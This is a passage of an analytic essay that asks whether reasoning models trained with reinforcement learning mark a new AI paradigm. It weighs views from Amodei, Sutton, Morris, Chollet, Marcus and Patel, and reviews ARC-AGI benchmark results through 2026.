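A defender can reduce the number of axes by grouping quantities that draw on the same resource. The abstract of a 2026 conference talk, Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, treats longer chains of thought, teams of agents and scaffolds (software that calls a model repeatedly and manages its work) as ways to get better performance from more inference. On this reading, agents and samples belong to one axis, but they differ in speed. Brown notes in his slides that a single chain of thought eventually takes too long for the user, and that running attempts in parallel saves time but uses compute less efficiently. Context length looks more like a limit on the other quantities than an axis of its own, since a long chain of thought has to fit in the context.

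However, the same kind of grouping can be used to argue that inference-time compute is not a new paradigm. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", chiefly training compute, data and inference compute. If samples and agents belong together because they all use inference compute, inference and training could also be grouped together because both use compute. Scaling inference would then just be another way of increasing the resources in an existing formula.

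It seems better to count a new axis as a new paradigm only if results keep improving as the quantity it measures grows by several factors of ten. Majority voting would fail this test. It raised the MATH score of Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, from 33.6 to 50.3 percent, according to Brown, but such gains flatten out before 100 samples, which is less than two factors of ten. OpenAI's charts for o1 covered about two factors of ten, which is not a large range either. Since then, Brown reports, thinking times have grown from seconds with o1 to minutes with o3, hours with the model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and days or weeks with scaffolds. From ten seconds to a week is a factor of about 60,000. But these are different systems, so they don't lie on a single curve, and thinking time is only a rough guide to compute.

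Generating many samples works much better when something can pick out the right answer, as in the programming olympiad. Whether the number of samples counts as an axis therefore depends on the task. The same may be true of teams of agents, whose gains researchers have measured separately.

The breadth requirement is harder for RL to meet. Amodei himself claimed large gains only on "certain select, objectively measurable tasks" and on reasoning that resembles those tasks. In OpenAI's launch results, o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but the size of the gain varied a lot. With a single attempt at each graduate-level science question, o1 scored 33 points higher than GPT-4o in physics, 25 points higher in chemistry and only 8 points higher in biology.

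A comparison from February 2025 shows more clearly how different the two axes were. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest pretrained model at the time and did not reason before answering, and o3-mini was a small reasoning model. These scores come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025):

| Benchmark | GPT-4.5 (%) | o3-mini, high setting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| GPQA (science) | 71.4 | 79.7 |
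| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance software work) | 32.6 | 10.8 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 85.1 | 81.1 |

More pretraining helped with mathematics too, since GPT-4o had scored 9.3 percent on the same AIME, but it would probably have been a very expensive way to reach o3-mini's score. The larger model did better than o3-mini on freelance work and general knowledge. In early 2025, RL helped with more than mathematics, but on too narrow a range of tasks to replace pretraining.

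A defender could also require that developers spend substantial compute on a new axis before it counts as a paradigm. When Amodei wrote his essay, every company was still spending little on RL, so the paradigm he described did not yet meet this requirement. By Karpathy's account, it did by the end of 2025. The requirement is easy to apply, but spending reflects what companies believe, and they can all be wrong, so it is useful mainly in combination with measured gains.

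Under these requirements, RL has a strong claim to being a new paradigm, inference-time compute has a good one, and majority voting has almost none. But nobody fixed the thresholds in advance, so someone who chooses them after seeing which quantities worked can get nearly any number of paradigms.

### A recipe or a principle

The word "paradigm" would be ambiguous even if we had a perfect way to count axes. A new paradigm can mean a new training recipe, which covers what developers train on, reward and scale, or it can mean a newly discovered principle of intelligence. Developers can change the recipe a great deal without discovering a new principle.

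Amodei uses "paradigm" to mean the recipe. He called DeepSeek-V3, a pretrained model of the older kind, "the real innovation", and found R1 "much less interesting" as innovation or engineering, even though it belonged to the new paradigm. In a 2026 interview he stressed what RL scaling has in common with pretraining, which is consistent with this usage.

Karpathy's usage is looser still. He puts "paradigm changes" in quotation marks, and his list also includes an image generator and vibe coding, his term for making software by describing it in English and ignoring the code. But he also makes a stronger claim about the abilities RL gives models, which experiments can test. He argues that earlier methods would have struggled to teach these reasoning strategies because nobody knew what a good chain of thought looks like for a language model, so the model had to find what worked through RL.

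OpenAI used "paradigm" and "axis" more or less interchangeably. Its GPT-4.5 announcement calls pretraining and reasoning "two complementary paradigms" and, in the next sentence, "two axes of intelligence". OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told The Decoder that a model needs knowledge before it can build reasoning on top (*GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*). Wei's slides likewise mark the first paradigm as "still ongoing". Developers combine these methods, and nobody at OpenAI was suggesting that reasoning had refuted pretraining.

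Brown also means a recipe, but he sees its generality as new. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat a world champion in 2016, took around 30 seconds per move and was worse than top humans if it had to play instantly. Its search method suited Go but not poker, he told Sequoia Capital, whereas o1 can think for longer about many kinds of problem. He ends his Stanford slides with the Bitter Lesson, Richard Sutton's thesis that general methods that use computation win in the long run. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. *o1 a technical primer* calls inference-time scaling "a new frontier of the bitter lesson", which treats the new axis as an application of an existing principle.

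Altman's statements are harder to interpret. At o1's launch he announced "a new paradigm: AI that can do general-purpose complex reasoning", according to CoinGape's *Sam Altman Highlights OpenAI o1 Capabilities In New Launch*. He was promoting a product, and the phrase describes what it does. Three months later he said that o3 began the "next phase" of AI, as Goldman (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*.

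Ilge Akkaya of the o1 team comes closer to a claim about principles. She called o1 "fundamentally different from what we're used to with LLMs", but the only difference she named was that it was trained with RL to think. In the same interview, she also called ChatGPT a paradigm shift because it gave the public a universal interface.

Only McGrew plainly makes the larger claim. He counts reasoning as one of three fundamental concepts behind increasingly intelligent machines, along with transformer language models (the transformer is the network design nearly all language models use) and scaled pretraining. He expects no others by 2035. He excludes training a model's personality because it takes a lot of human judgement and has no clear scaling law. He includes reasoning because people's private thoughts are mostly missing from the text they publish, so a model that only imitates that text learns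 from the results of thinking and very little of the process. This argument has little to do with budgets. If RL lets a model discover that process for itself, McGrew has a case for a new principle, and that case depends on what RL adds to a pretrained model.

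## The view that reasoning models continue the old paradigm

Amodei seems to have taken both sides of this question. In January 2025 he wrote that RL on chains of thought had shifted the paradigm. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still held a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017 and had seen very little that conflicted with it. If he is right, RL on language models continues an approach that was already working.

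The AI researcher Jack Morris sees a different kind of continuity. He argues that progress still comes from new sources of data, which researchers exploit with methods that are decades old.

### The Big Blob of Compute

Amodei called his 2017 document "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argued in it that clever techniques matter little compared with a few basic ingredients. In 2026 he listed seven:

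1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data, which should cover a broad range of things
4. how long the model trains
5. an objective that developers can keep scaling
6. normalization of the numbers inside the network
7. conditioning, which, like normalization, keeps the calculation numerically stable

The fifth factor, the objective, matters most here. An objective is what training is meant to improve. Amodei counts both next-token prediction and RL as objectives that scale, and under RL he includes rewards from both automatic checks and more subjective sources such as human preferences. A reasoning model therefore fits his hypothesis as well as GPT-3 does.

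He hadn't published the document, so he could have read this into it after o1. But he had given much the same account in August 2023, a year before o1, in an earlier interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. He already included RL as one possible objective. The rest of the list differed slightly, with model size and "symmetries" (a network design that suits the structure of the data) but not training time. Amodei had forgotten one of the seven factors, and said there could as well have been five or nine.

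In 2023, before anyone outside OpenAI had seen a reasoning model, he also treated RL as the fallback if bigger models stopped getting better. He thought this unlikely, but if it happened he would blame next-token prediction. In a computer program, a few rare tokens can decide whether the code works, while most of the loss comes from tokens that affect only how it looks. A model could keep getting better at predicting the tokens that affect appearance while learning little about the ones that make the code work. Developers would then have to use "some kind of RL", which would slow them down because someone has to design the reward, whereas next-token prediction needs only existing text.

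### "The same scaling"

In the 2026 interview Amodei went further and said Anthropic was "seeing the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training". He pointed to other companies' published results, like OpenAI's charts for o1, on contests such as AIME. He said Anthropic saw this scaling on a wide variety of RL tasks, but he gave no figures.

Patel objected that the public could follow pretraining's progress over many orders of magnitude of compute, but that RL had "no publicly known scaling law". This was slightly out of date, as Khatri and colleagues had published their RL scaling curve four months earlier. That curve supports Amodei only in part. It is predictable, as pretraining is, but it flattens at a ceiling.

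Amodei also expects RL to generalize as pretraining did. He recalled that GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of literary text, and getting better at that text didn't help much with other kinds. GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on a broad sample of web pages, did generalize. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, a crude linear regression that it hadn't been specifically trained to do. Amodei thinks RL is broadening in the same way, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

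Experiments can count against this prediction. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a Qwen model and a Google Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems made the Qwen model better at programming but did not improve it broadly. These results look more like GPT-1 than GPT-2. Amodei could reply that two subjects are still a narrow range and that 200 training steps is a short run. Equally mixed results after long training on hundreds of kinds of task would be harder for him to explain.

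### How Amodei can hold both views

Amodei's statements of 2025 and 2026 are compatible. The paradigm shift Amodei described was a change in what developers scale, whereas the 2017 hypothesis is about why scaling works. When developers started spending heavily on RL, they changed what they were scaling, but on Amodei's account they learned nothing new about why models improve.

In June 2026 Amodei still treated the whole history as one phenomenon, writing that AI's scaling laws had "over a decade of empirical evidence" behind them. Kaplan and colleagues had published their laws for language models only six years earlier, so he was presumably also counting speech recognition and game-playing, where he had noticed the pattern between 2014 and 2017.

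The evidence about RL did change between the two statements. In 2025 he claimed large gains only on tasks with measurable results and on similar reasoning. A year later he said that models already generalized substantially from tasks with automatic checks to tasks without them. He still had a little doubt about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. But he thought that pretraining and RL, together with what a model can learn from a long input, might be enough "within the existing paradigm" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. He was by then counting RL, the new paradigm of 2025, as part of the existing one.

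### What would count against the hypothesis

Amodei's hypothesis seems compatible with almost any result. A supporter could explain a stall in pretraining by saying the objective was wrong, and a stall in RL by saying the reward didn't scale or the tasks were too narrow. If a new network design performs much better, a supporter could say the old design kept the compute from being used effectively. This is how Amodei explains the advantage of transformers over LSTMs, an older kind of network that has trouble using information from far back in a text.

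The hypothesis could have been proved wrong, however. Amodei recalled that in 2017 some people worked on reasoning separately from language models. If they had been right, a good reasoner would have needed a special component, and more training would not have turned an ordinary language model into one. DeepSeek got R1-Zero by applying RL to an ordinary language model, which is evidence for Amodei's view.

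His remark that an LSTM's scaling curve would have a different slope also suggests a test. A worse slope matters much more than a fixed handicap because the extra compute it requires keeps multiplying as the loss falls. Under the power law from Kaplan and colleagues, halving the loss takes 2^(1/b) times as much compute. With b at 0.05, that is 2^20, or about a million. A worse design with b at 0.04 needs 2^25, or about 34 million, which is 32 times as much. After a second halving, the gap is a factor of about 1,000, so a bigger budget can't make up for the worse slope for long. If researchers kept finding techniques that changed the slope this much, Amodei would be wrong that cleverness matters little, even if every curve stayed smooth.

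A failure of RL could also count against his view, but only if he said beforehand how many kinds of task and how much RL compute would be enough, so that the failure couldn't be blamed on too little of either. If RL met those thresholds without improving performance outside the training tasks, and a new mechanism did improve it with the same compute and data, that would be strong evidence that his list was missing something.

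### The Bitter Lesson

Amodei regards his hypothesis as basically the same as the one in Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL, drew his lesson from 70 years of AI research. Computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers tend to work as if the amount they have is fixed, so they build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps for a while, but then progress levels off, and someone overtakes them with a general method that uses far more computation.

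His first example is chess. in 1997, a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, with learning from self-play as well as search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

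Reasoning models use more of both search and learning, the two methods that Sutton singles out. RL is a form of learning, and a chain of thought serves partly as search when the model abandons one approach and tries another. This search is far less systematic than a chess program's. R1-Zero fits Sutton's argument well, since DeepSeek gave it no advice on how to reason.

This hypothesis is stricter than Amodei's in that it is clearer what would refute it. The evidence against it would be programs built on expert knowledge that kept their lead over general methods while available compute grew by several orders of magnitude. One such program would only be an exception, but a series of them would undermine most of the lesson.

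But Sutton's essay supports continuity with AI's long history better than it supports continuity with pretraining. Sutton wanted agents that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A model that has learned to predict human text contains a great deal of what people have discovered, while RL with automatic checks lets it discover some things for itself. On this reading, pretraining on human text departed from the method Sutton recommended, and RL moved back towards it. Since writing the essay, Sutton has become a critic of language models.

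### Old methods, new data

In a 2025 essay, which Freethink reprinted as *There are no new ideas in AI*, Morris identifies four big breakthroughs that led to today's language models and argues that each came from an old method and a new source of data.

| Breakthrough | Method | New source of data |
|---|---|---|
| Deep neural networks, from 2012 | Supervised learning | ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images |
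| Transformer language models, from 2017 | Supervised learning, with a loss that goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s | Text from the web |
| RL from human feedback, 2022 | RL, with policy gradients from 1992 | People's ratings of text |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | The same family of RL methods | Automatic verifiers, such as calculators and compilers |

Morris calls a data source "new" if researchers were using it at scale for the first time. He thinks the networks were replaceable, and that without transformers, researchers might have settled on LSTMs or something else to learn from the web. His main evidence is a project in which researchers spent about a year adjusting a state-space model, a different kind of network, until it performed about as well as a transformer trained on the same data. Morris takes this as a hint that there is an upper limit to what any model can learn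 from a given dataset.

The evidence is weak for such a large claim. Two designs can perform equally well and both be far below the limit. If it takes a year of adjustments to match a transformer, the design also matters quite a lot in practice. Even Amodei, who is skeptical of clever techniques, expected LSTMs to scale differently.

Khatri and colleagues came closer to testing the claim for RL, because they kept the problems fixed and changed the method. Two newer formulas for turning rewards into updates had much higher ceilings than an established one. The change in numerical precision also raised the ceiling a lot, so the data alone didn't set it. Morris could answer that the problems impose some final limit and all these methods were below it. That may be true, but nobody can measure such a limit, so it doesn't help much in deciding whether to look for a better method or more problems.

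Even if Morris is right about all four breakthroughs, he may not have shown that reasoning models continue the old paradigm. He calls the breakthroughs "the real paradigm shifts" and denies only that they came from new ideas. By his standard the transformer wasn't a new idea either, and the underlying mechanisms of modern AI arguably all existed by the 1990s. A standard that nothing has met in 30 years can't be used to judge whether o1 was a bigger change than GPT-4. It does give some indication of where to expect the next change. Morris thinks it may come from video or robots, and doubts that it will come from a better version of RL.

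He also concedes that verifiers were a new source of data. Anyone who judges novelty by where the training signal comes from can accept his whole history and still conclude that reasoning models were a new paradigm. The strongest reply is that verifiers were new only to language models. Years earlier, AlphaGo learned from wins and losses at Go, which were determined by the rules of the game.

### Whether a verifier is data

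A verifier supplies very little data. A check that returns "right" or "wrong" gives at most one bit of information about an attempt, however long the attempt is. R1-Zero's training included roughly 5.3 million attempts, so the checks supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes. The base model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Apart from the problems themselves, nearly all the text in the reinforcement learning stage was written by the model. A few bits can still be very useful when they identify the one attempt in eight that worked, but they do this by selecting among attempts the model has already written.

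Training on problems with checkable answers also runs out of data differently from training on text. Khatri and colleagues trained on about 52,000 problems with 16 attempts at each, so one full pass produced roughly 830,000 attempts. To use more compute, they went through the same problems again. Unlike a second pass over a text, this produces new training data, because the model has changed since the first pass and makes new attempts. The problems can be reused this way only until the model solves them every time.

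RL and supervised fine-tuning also teach a model different things. Cheng and colleagues compared them in a simplified mathematical model, where a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Suppose it picks strategies A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only A and B work on a training problem. RL with a very small penalty for drifting from its original behaviour removes C and keeps the ratio between A and B, which rise to 0.67 and 0.33. (With no penalty, A's probability goes to 1.) Fine-tuning on a teacher's solution that uses B instead pushes B's probability towards 1 and discards A, even though A also works.

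Their experiments mostly agree with this picture. When they fine-tuned the Gemma model on 40,000 mathematics solutions written by a larger Qwen model, it got worse on every kind of task they tested outside mathematics. The smaller Qwen model, whose outputs were more like the larger one's, declined less. It even beat the versions trained with RL on a graduate-level science test, so imitation isn't always worse. But training a model on correct solutions clearly affects it differently from training it with a program that recognizes them, even when both use mathematics.

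A verifier is better described as a way of turning compute into data, which brings the two versions of the continuity view close together. Amodei had said in 2023 that a shortage of data probably wouldn't block progress, partly because there were many ways to generate it. Where an automatic check exists, developers now generate data by having the model attempt problems, and they need people to supply more problems and checks. Morris predicted that researchers would spend 2025 and 2026 competing to verify everything that could be verified. In February 2026, Patel asked Amodei why whole companies existed to build exercises in using Slack. Amodei answered that Anthropic, at least, wanted enough varied data for the model to generalize, as it had with text, rather than to teach every skill separately.

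## How critics of language models read the shift

Some researchers had argued for years that bigger pretraining runs would not produce AGI, and reasoning models divided them. François Chollet and Gary Marcus thought these models broke with the old approach and worked because of ingredients that critics had been asking for. Richard Sutton, Yann LeCun and others thought the most important ingredient was still missing, whether or not the shift counted as a new paradigm.

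### o3 on the ARC puzzles

Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, published a set of puzzles in 2019 now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so remembering old answers helps little. GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020, and GPT-4o 5 percent in 2024.

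In December 2024 OpenAI let the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, test a preview of o3, the successor to o1. Chollet reported and explained the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). o3 scored 75.7 percent on 100 unpublished "semi-private" puzzles with six attempts at each. With 1,024 attempts at each, it scored 87.5 percent and used about 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize later estimated that the smaller run cost $26 per puzzle and the larger one $4,560. It had paid people about $5 per puzzle to solve them.

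The smaller run used 33.5 million tokens and the larger one 5.7 billion, but attempts averaged about 56,000 tokens in both. OpenAI used the extra compute to make more attempts rather than longer ones. The score rose 11.8 points, or about five for each tenfold increase in compute.

OpenAI said it had trained this version of o3 on 75 percent of ARC's public training set, or about 300 puzzles. ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training, so outsiders couldn't tell how much it had helped.

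### Stored programs and new ones

Chollet thinks of a language model as a store of millions of small programs, learned from human text. A prompt fetches the program that fits it best, and the model applies that program to the input. With enough training data, such a model can become good at any given task, but it fails when nothing in the store fits. Suppose it has learned to reflect a grid and to recolor the largest shape, but has never seen a puzzle that needs both. It would have to combine the two programs into a new one, and Chollet thought the GPT models couldn't do that.

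He suggested that o3 finds the combination by searching through chains of thought, each of which is a program in ordinary language that the model writes and then follows. He supposed that o3 explores many chains, backs out of the bad ones, and uses a second model to judge which look promising, somewhat as DeepMind's AlphaZero explores moves in a board game. He concluded that o3 had fixed the fundamental limitation of language models. Scaling up what developers did from 2019 to 2023 would not have been enough, he wrote, and further progress "is about new ideas".

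Chollet also had two reservations about o3. Because a computer can't run ordinary language and check the result against the puzzle, he thought o3 would depend on the second model's judgment, which might fail on unfamiliar problems. He believed too that o3 had learned from chains of thought written by people and labeled by experts, whereas AlphaZero had taught itself.

### What OpenAI said about o3

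Chollet wrote that outsiders could "only speculate" about how o3 worked in detail. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese said that the o models were still "just" language models and that o3 beat o1 because OpenAI had done more RL.

DeepSeek's results a month later made the simpler account more plausible. R1-Zero had learned through RL alone to check its work and backtrack, with no separate search program. This doesn't show how OpenAI built o3, but it does show that a model can learn to reason at length without the program search Chollet described. Such a search isn't needed to explain o3's token counts either. Chollet took the tens of millions of tokens per puzzle as a sign of an enormous search through possible programs, but 1,024 separate attempts of 56,000 tokens each add up to about 57 million,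 and a simple vote could then have picked the answer.

Chollet overstated his case when he wrote that o3's improvement "proves that architecture is everything", at least if architecture means the design of the network. His narrower claim, that more pretraining would not have produced the same improvement, has better support. GPT-4.5, which had far more pretraining than GPT-4o, scored only about 10 percent, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*.

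The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview. OpenAI had tuned it for chat, gave it less compute per question and said it had not trained the model directly on ARC. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports that it scored 41 percent on the semi-private puzzles at its low reasoning setting and 53 percent at medium. These scores are well below the preview's but about ten times GPT-4o's. Because the tuning and compute had also changed, the drop from the preview can't be attributed to the missing ARC training.

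On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format, the released o3 scored under 3 percent. If o3 had fixed the fundamental limitation of language models, it should have done better on new puzzles of a familiar kind. ARC Prize put "New ideas still needed" at the top of its analysis.

### Did Chollet move the goalposts?

Chollet had long argued that language models would not scale to AGI, and their failure on ARC was his best-known evidence. When o3 did well, some commenters on internet forums complained that he had put it in a new category instead of admitting he was wrong. One added that the label hardly mattered, because o3 was an equally big step towards AGI either way. Others defended Chollet and said that the people calling o3 "scaling" were the ones being misleading, because earlier arguments about scaling had been about pretraining.

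Chollet's interest in search predates o3, so he clearly didn't invent it to explain o3 away, which gives his view some support. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024, he said that the approaches working well on ARC used discrete program search, which means trying out combinations of basic operations until one fits the examples. He was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would score 80 percent within a year. If one did, he would want to know how, because a model trained on millions of similar puzzles could owe its score to the overlap. *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, a forum post from before o3, records the same point about program search and notes that Patel was glad to see a skeptic commit to a test instead of changing the standard later.

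However, he had asked for search over programs that a computer can run and check. He then credited o3 with search over ordinary text, which is much looser, and even that was a guess about how o3 worked. If "search" covers any model that tries one approach and then another, it is hard to imagine a reasoning model that would have proved him wrong.

Whether Chollet's forecast failed also depends on whether o3 is a language model. A version of o3 passed 80 percent about six months after the podcast, so the forecast failed if o3 is one, as McAleese said. OpenAI disclosed training on 300 or so puzzles, far fewer than the millions Chollet had worried about, though it gave no further details. It seems fair to credit him with seeing that the improvement would come from computation aimed at the particular problem, and to fault him for doubting that a language model could do it.

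Chollet later used the term "test-time adaptation" for methods that let a system change its own state in response to an unfamiliar problem. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) called reasoning systems a new technology "on par with the invention of LLMs", but said AGI still needed new ideas.

### ARC scores since o3

ARC Prize already considered ARC-AGI-1 nearly saturated in December 2024, when a combination of small contest entries could score 81 percent. Models have since made most of their progress on its successors.

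| Benchmark | Date | System | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | April 2025 | o3, medium setting | 2.9 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | late 2025 | Contest winner | 24.0 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Contest winner | 91.25 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.51 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 |

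The contest entries are specialized systems that run offline, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of commercial models. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) described the main theme of the 2025 contest as the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves its solution to one puzzle in response to feedback. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest, and that a network of just 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard. The small network's score fits Chollet's view that size isn't what matters most. But it also makes ARC-AGI-2 less convincing as a test of general intelligence, because few people would call a network that small generally intelligent.

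ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with unfamiliar games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no rules or stated goal and has to discover both by acting. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people need on their first try. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored below 1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

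Scores on these games depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and stores its notes. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9 percent with another harness, which also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. Constantin (2026) draws the skeptical conclusion in her title, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

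The harness can't explain most of the progress, though. With ARC Prize's own harness, the best score rose from 7.78 percent in July to 62.7 percent in September. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that preserving reasoning and condensing histories tripled GPT-5.6's score. But GPT-5.6 had started at 13.33 percent on the easier public games, and three times that is 40 percent, far short of Astra. It also seems odd to count memory as outside help, since a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would do badly at these games too.

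### Marcus and neurosymbolic AI

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, as in logic or computer code. In July 2024, he predicted in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* that generative AI would "soon flame out". A year later, after the release of o3 and xAI's Grok 4, he claimed vindication in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, partly because these models did better when they could write and run code.

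A commenter in *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, an online discussion of the essay, replied, "Looks like a surrender to me." The commenter thought that if giving a language model Python was a win for Marcus, AI companies had been winning since 2022. This is a little unfair, because Marcus had written in 2018 that deep learning should be one tool among many, and had never asked anyone to abandon it. But running code can't explain the shift of 2024, because R1 did well at mathematics without any tools.

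GPT-6 Astra gives Marcus better evidence. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing their mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the state of the game and plan its moves. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" but added that nobody knew how robust the ability was. In the same post, he predicted that Astra would have a lot of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

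Two other projects suggest that explicit programs help with ARC. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test it against what has happened so far, and plan with it. GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13.33 to 95.35 percent with the same parameters, although the harness reran low-scoring games and kept the better result. A computer can run these programs and show where they are wrong, which is close to what Chollet had found missing in o3. Case and Danger's program, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, scored 13.33 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles without a neural network. Combined with the neural system that had won in 2025, it scored 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard.

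Other critics of language models don't want symbols added. Sutton thinks a "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", because the Bitter Lesson still applies, and LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning, according to Scientific American.

The events of 2026 fit Sutton's objection fairly well. In July, researchers had to design a harness to make a model write down the rules of a game and test them. By September, Astra was writing symbolic models in a harness that did little more than preserve its memory. Marcus was right that symbols would be useful, but it seems training can produce them without anyone building them in. OpenAI has disclosed too little about Astra for us to know whether it trained the model specifically to write symbolic models.

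### What other critics think is missing

In September 2025 Sutton told Patel that language models were a dead end. He objects that they learn to imitate what people say instead of learning from what happens when they act. He wants an agent that has goals in the world and keeps learning throughout its life, as animals do. RL on verifiable rewards provides part of this, but the learning stops when the developer releases the model. When Patel raised mathematics as a possible counterexample, Sutton replied that working out the consequences of assumptions is closer to computation, whereas an agent has to learn about the physical world from experience.

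LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks AI still needs a world model, an internal model that lets a system predict the results of its actions. He wants it to learn largely from video and to plan in an abstract representation, without putting every step into words. He considers generating large numbers of tokens a crude way to reason.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, had done more than almost anyone to make scaling work. In November 2025 he told Patel that AI was returning to an "age of research" after about five years in which companies mostly scaled a known recipe. He thought the basic problem was that models generalize much worse than people. He compared current models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, while another practices for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect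 the second student to have the better career.

Patel himself made the most detailed case a few weeks later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Companies were paying for RL environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argued that training these skills in beforehand would be pointless if models were soon going to learn on the job as people do, and that if they weren't, AGI was not close. He quoted the researcher Beren Millidge, who compared the practice to the expert systems of earlier decades, when companies paid specialists to turn their knowledge into code.

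Patel's example is a biologist who looks at slides to decide whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel replied that every lab prepares its slides differently and every job involves many such small tasks. He argued that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training pipeline for each task. He expected AI companies to make progress on continual learning, but thought human-level performance might take another five to ten years.

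Chollet had made a related complaint about earlier models. According to *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he argued that human annotators had patched many of the models' weak spots with superficial fixes, which took a lot of labor and didn't scale.

### The reply from generalization

Patel's dilemma leaves out the possibility, which Amodei raised two months later, that training on enough varied skills will produce a general learner. A reader of Patel's essay had already developed this idea. The reader suggested that with enough different RL environments, a model might become able to enter an unfamiliar situation and work out what to do, keeping notes for itself instead of changing its parameters. The reader also argued that it's wrong to compare one model with one person. If a model needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job, but 10,000 copies can gather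 it at the same time, they need only a tenth as long. The reader conceded that this wouldn't work for every skill, since nobody can send 1,000 copies to fight 1,000 different wars.

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasonable test of the claim about unfamiliar situations, and models were failing it when Patel and the reader disagreed. By September 2026, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. Astra had to learn each game while playing it, so the result is evidence that in-context learning can replace some of what Patel wanted from continual learning.

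OpenAI may have trained Astra on many similar games. A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge raised this objection in advance, writing that even a score of 100 percent would be "irrelevant" for that reason. That seems too strong, because a model that practices on some games and then quickly learns others with different rules has generalized, though only within a narrow class. But the games can't test whether the learning lasts, because each is short enough for a model to keep its whole history in some form. Astra did far worse when it lost its earlier reasoning. An employee, by contrast, builds on months of experience, much of which nobody wrote down.

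### Mathematics and software in 2026

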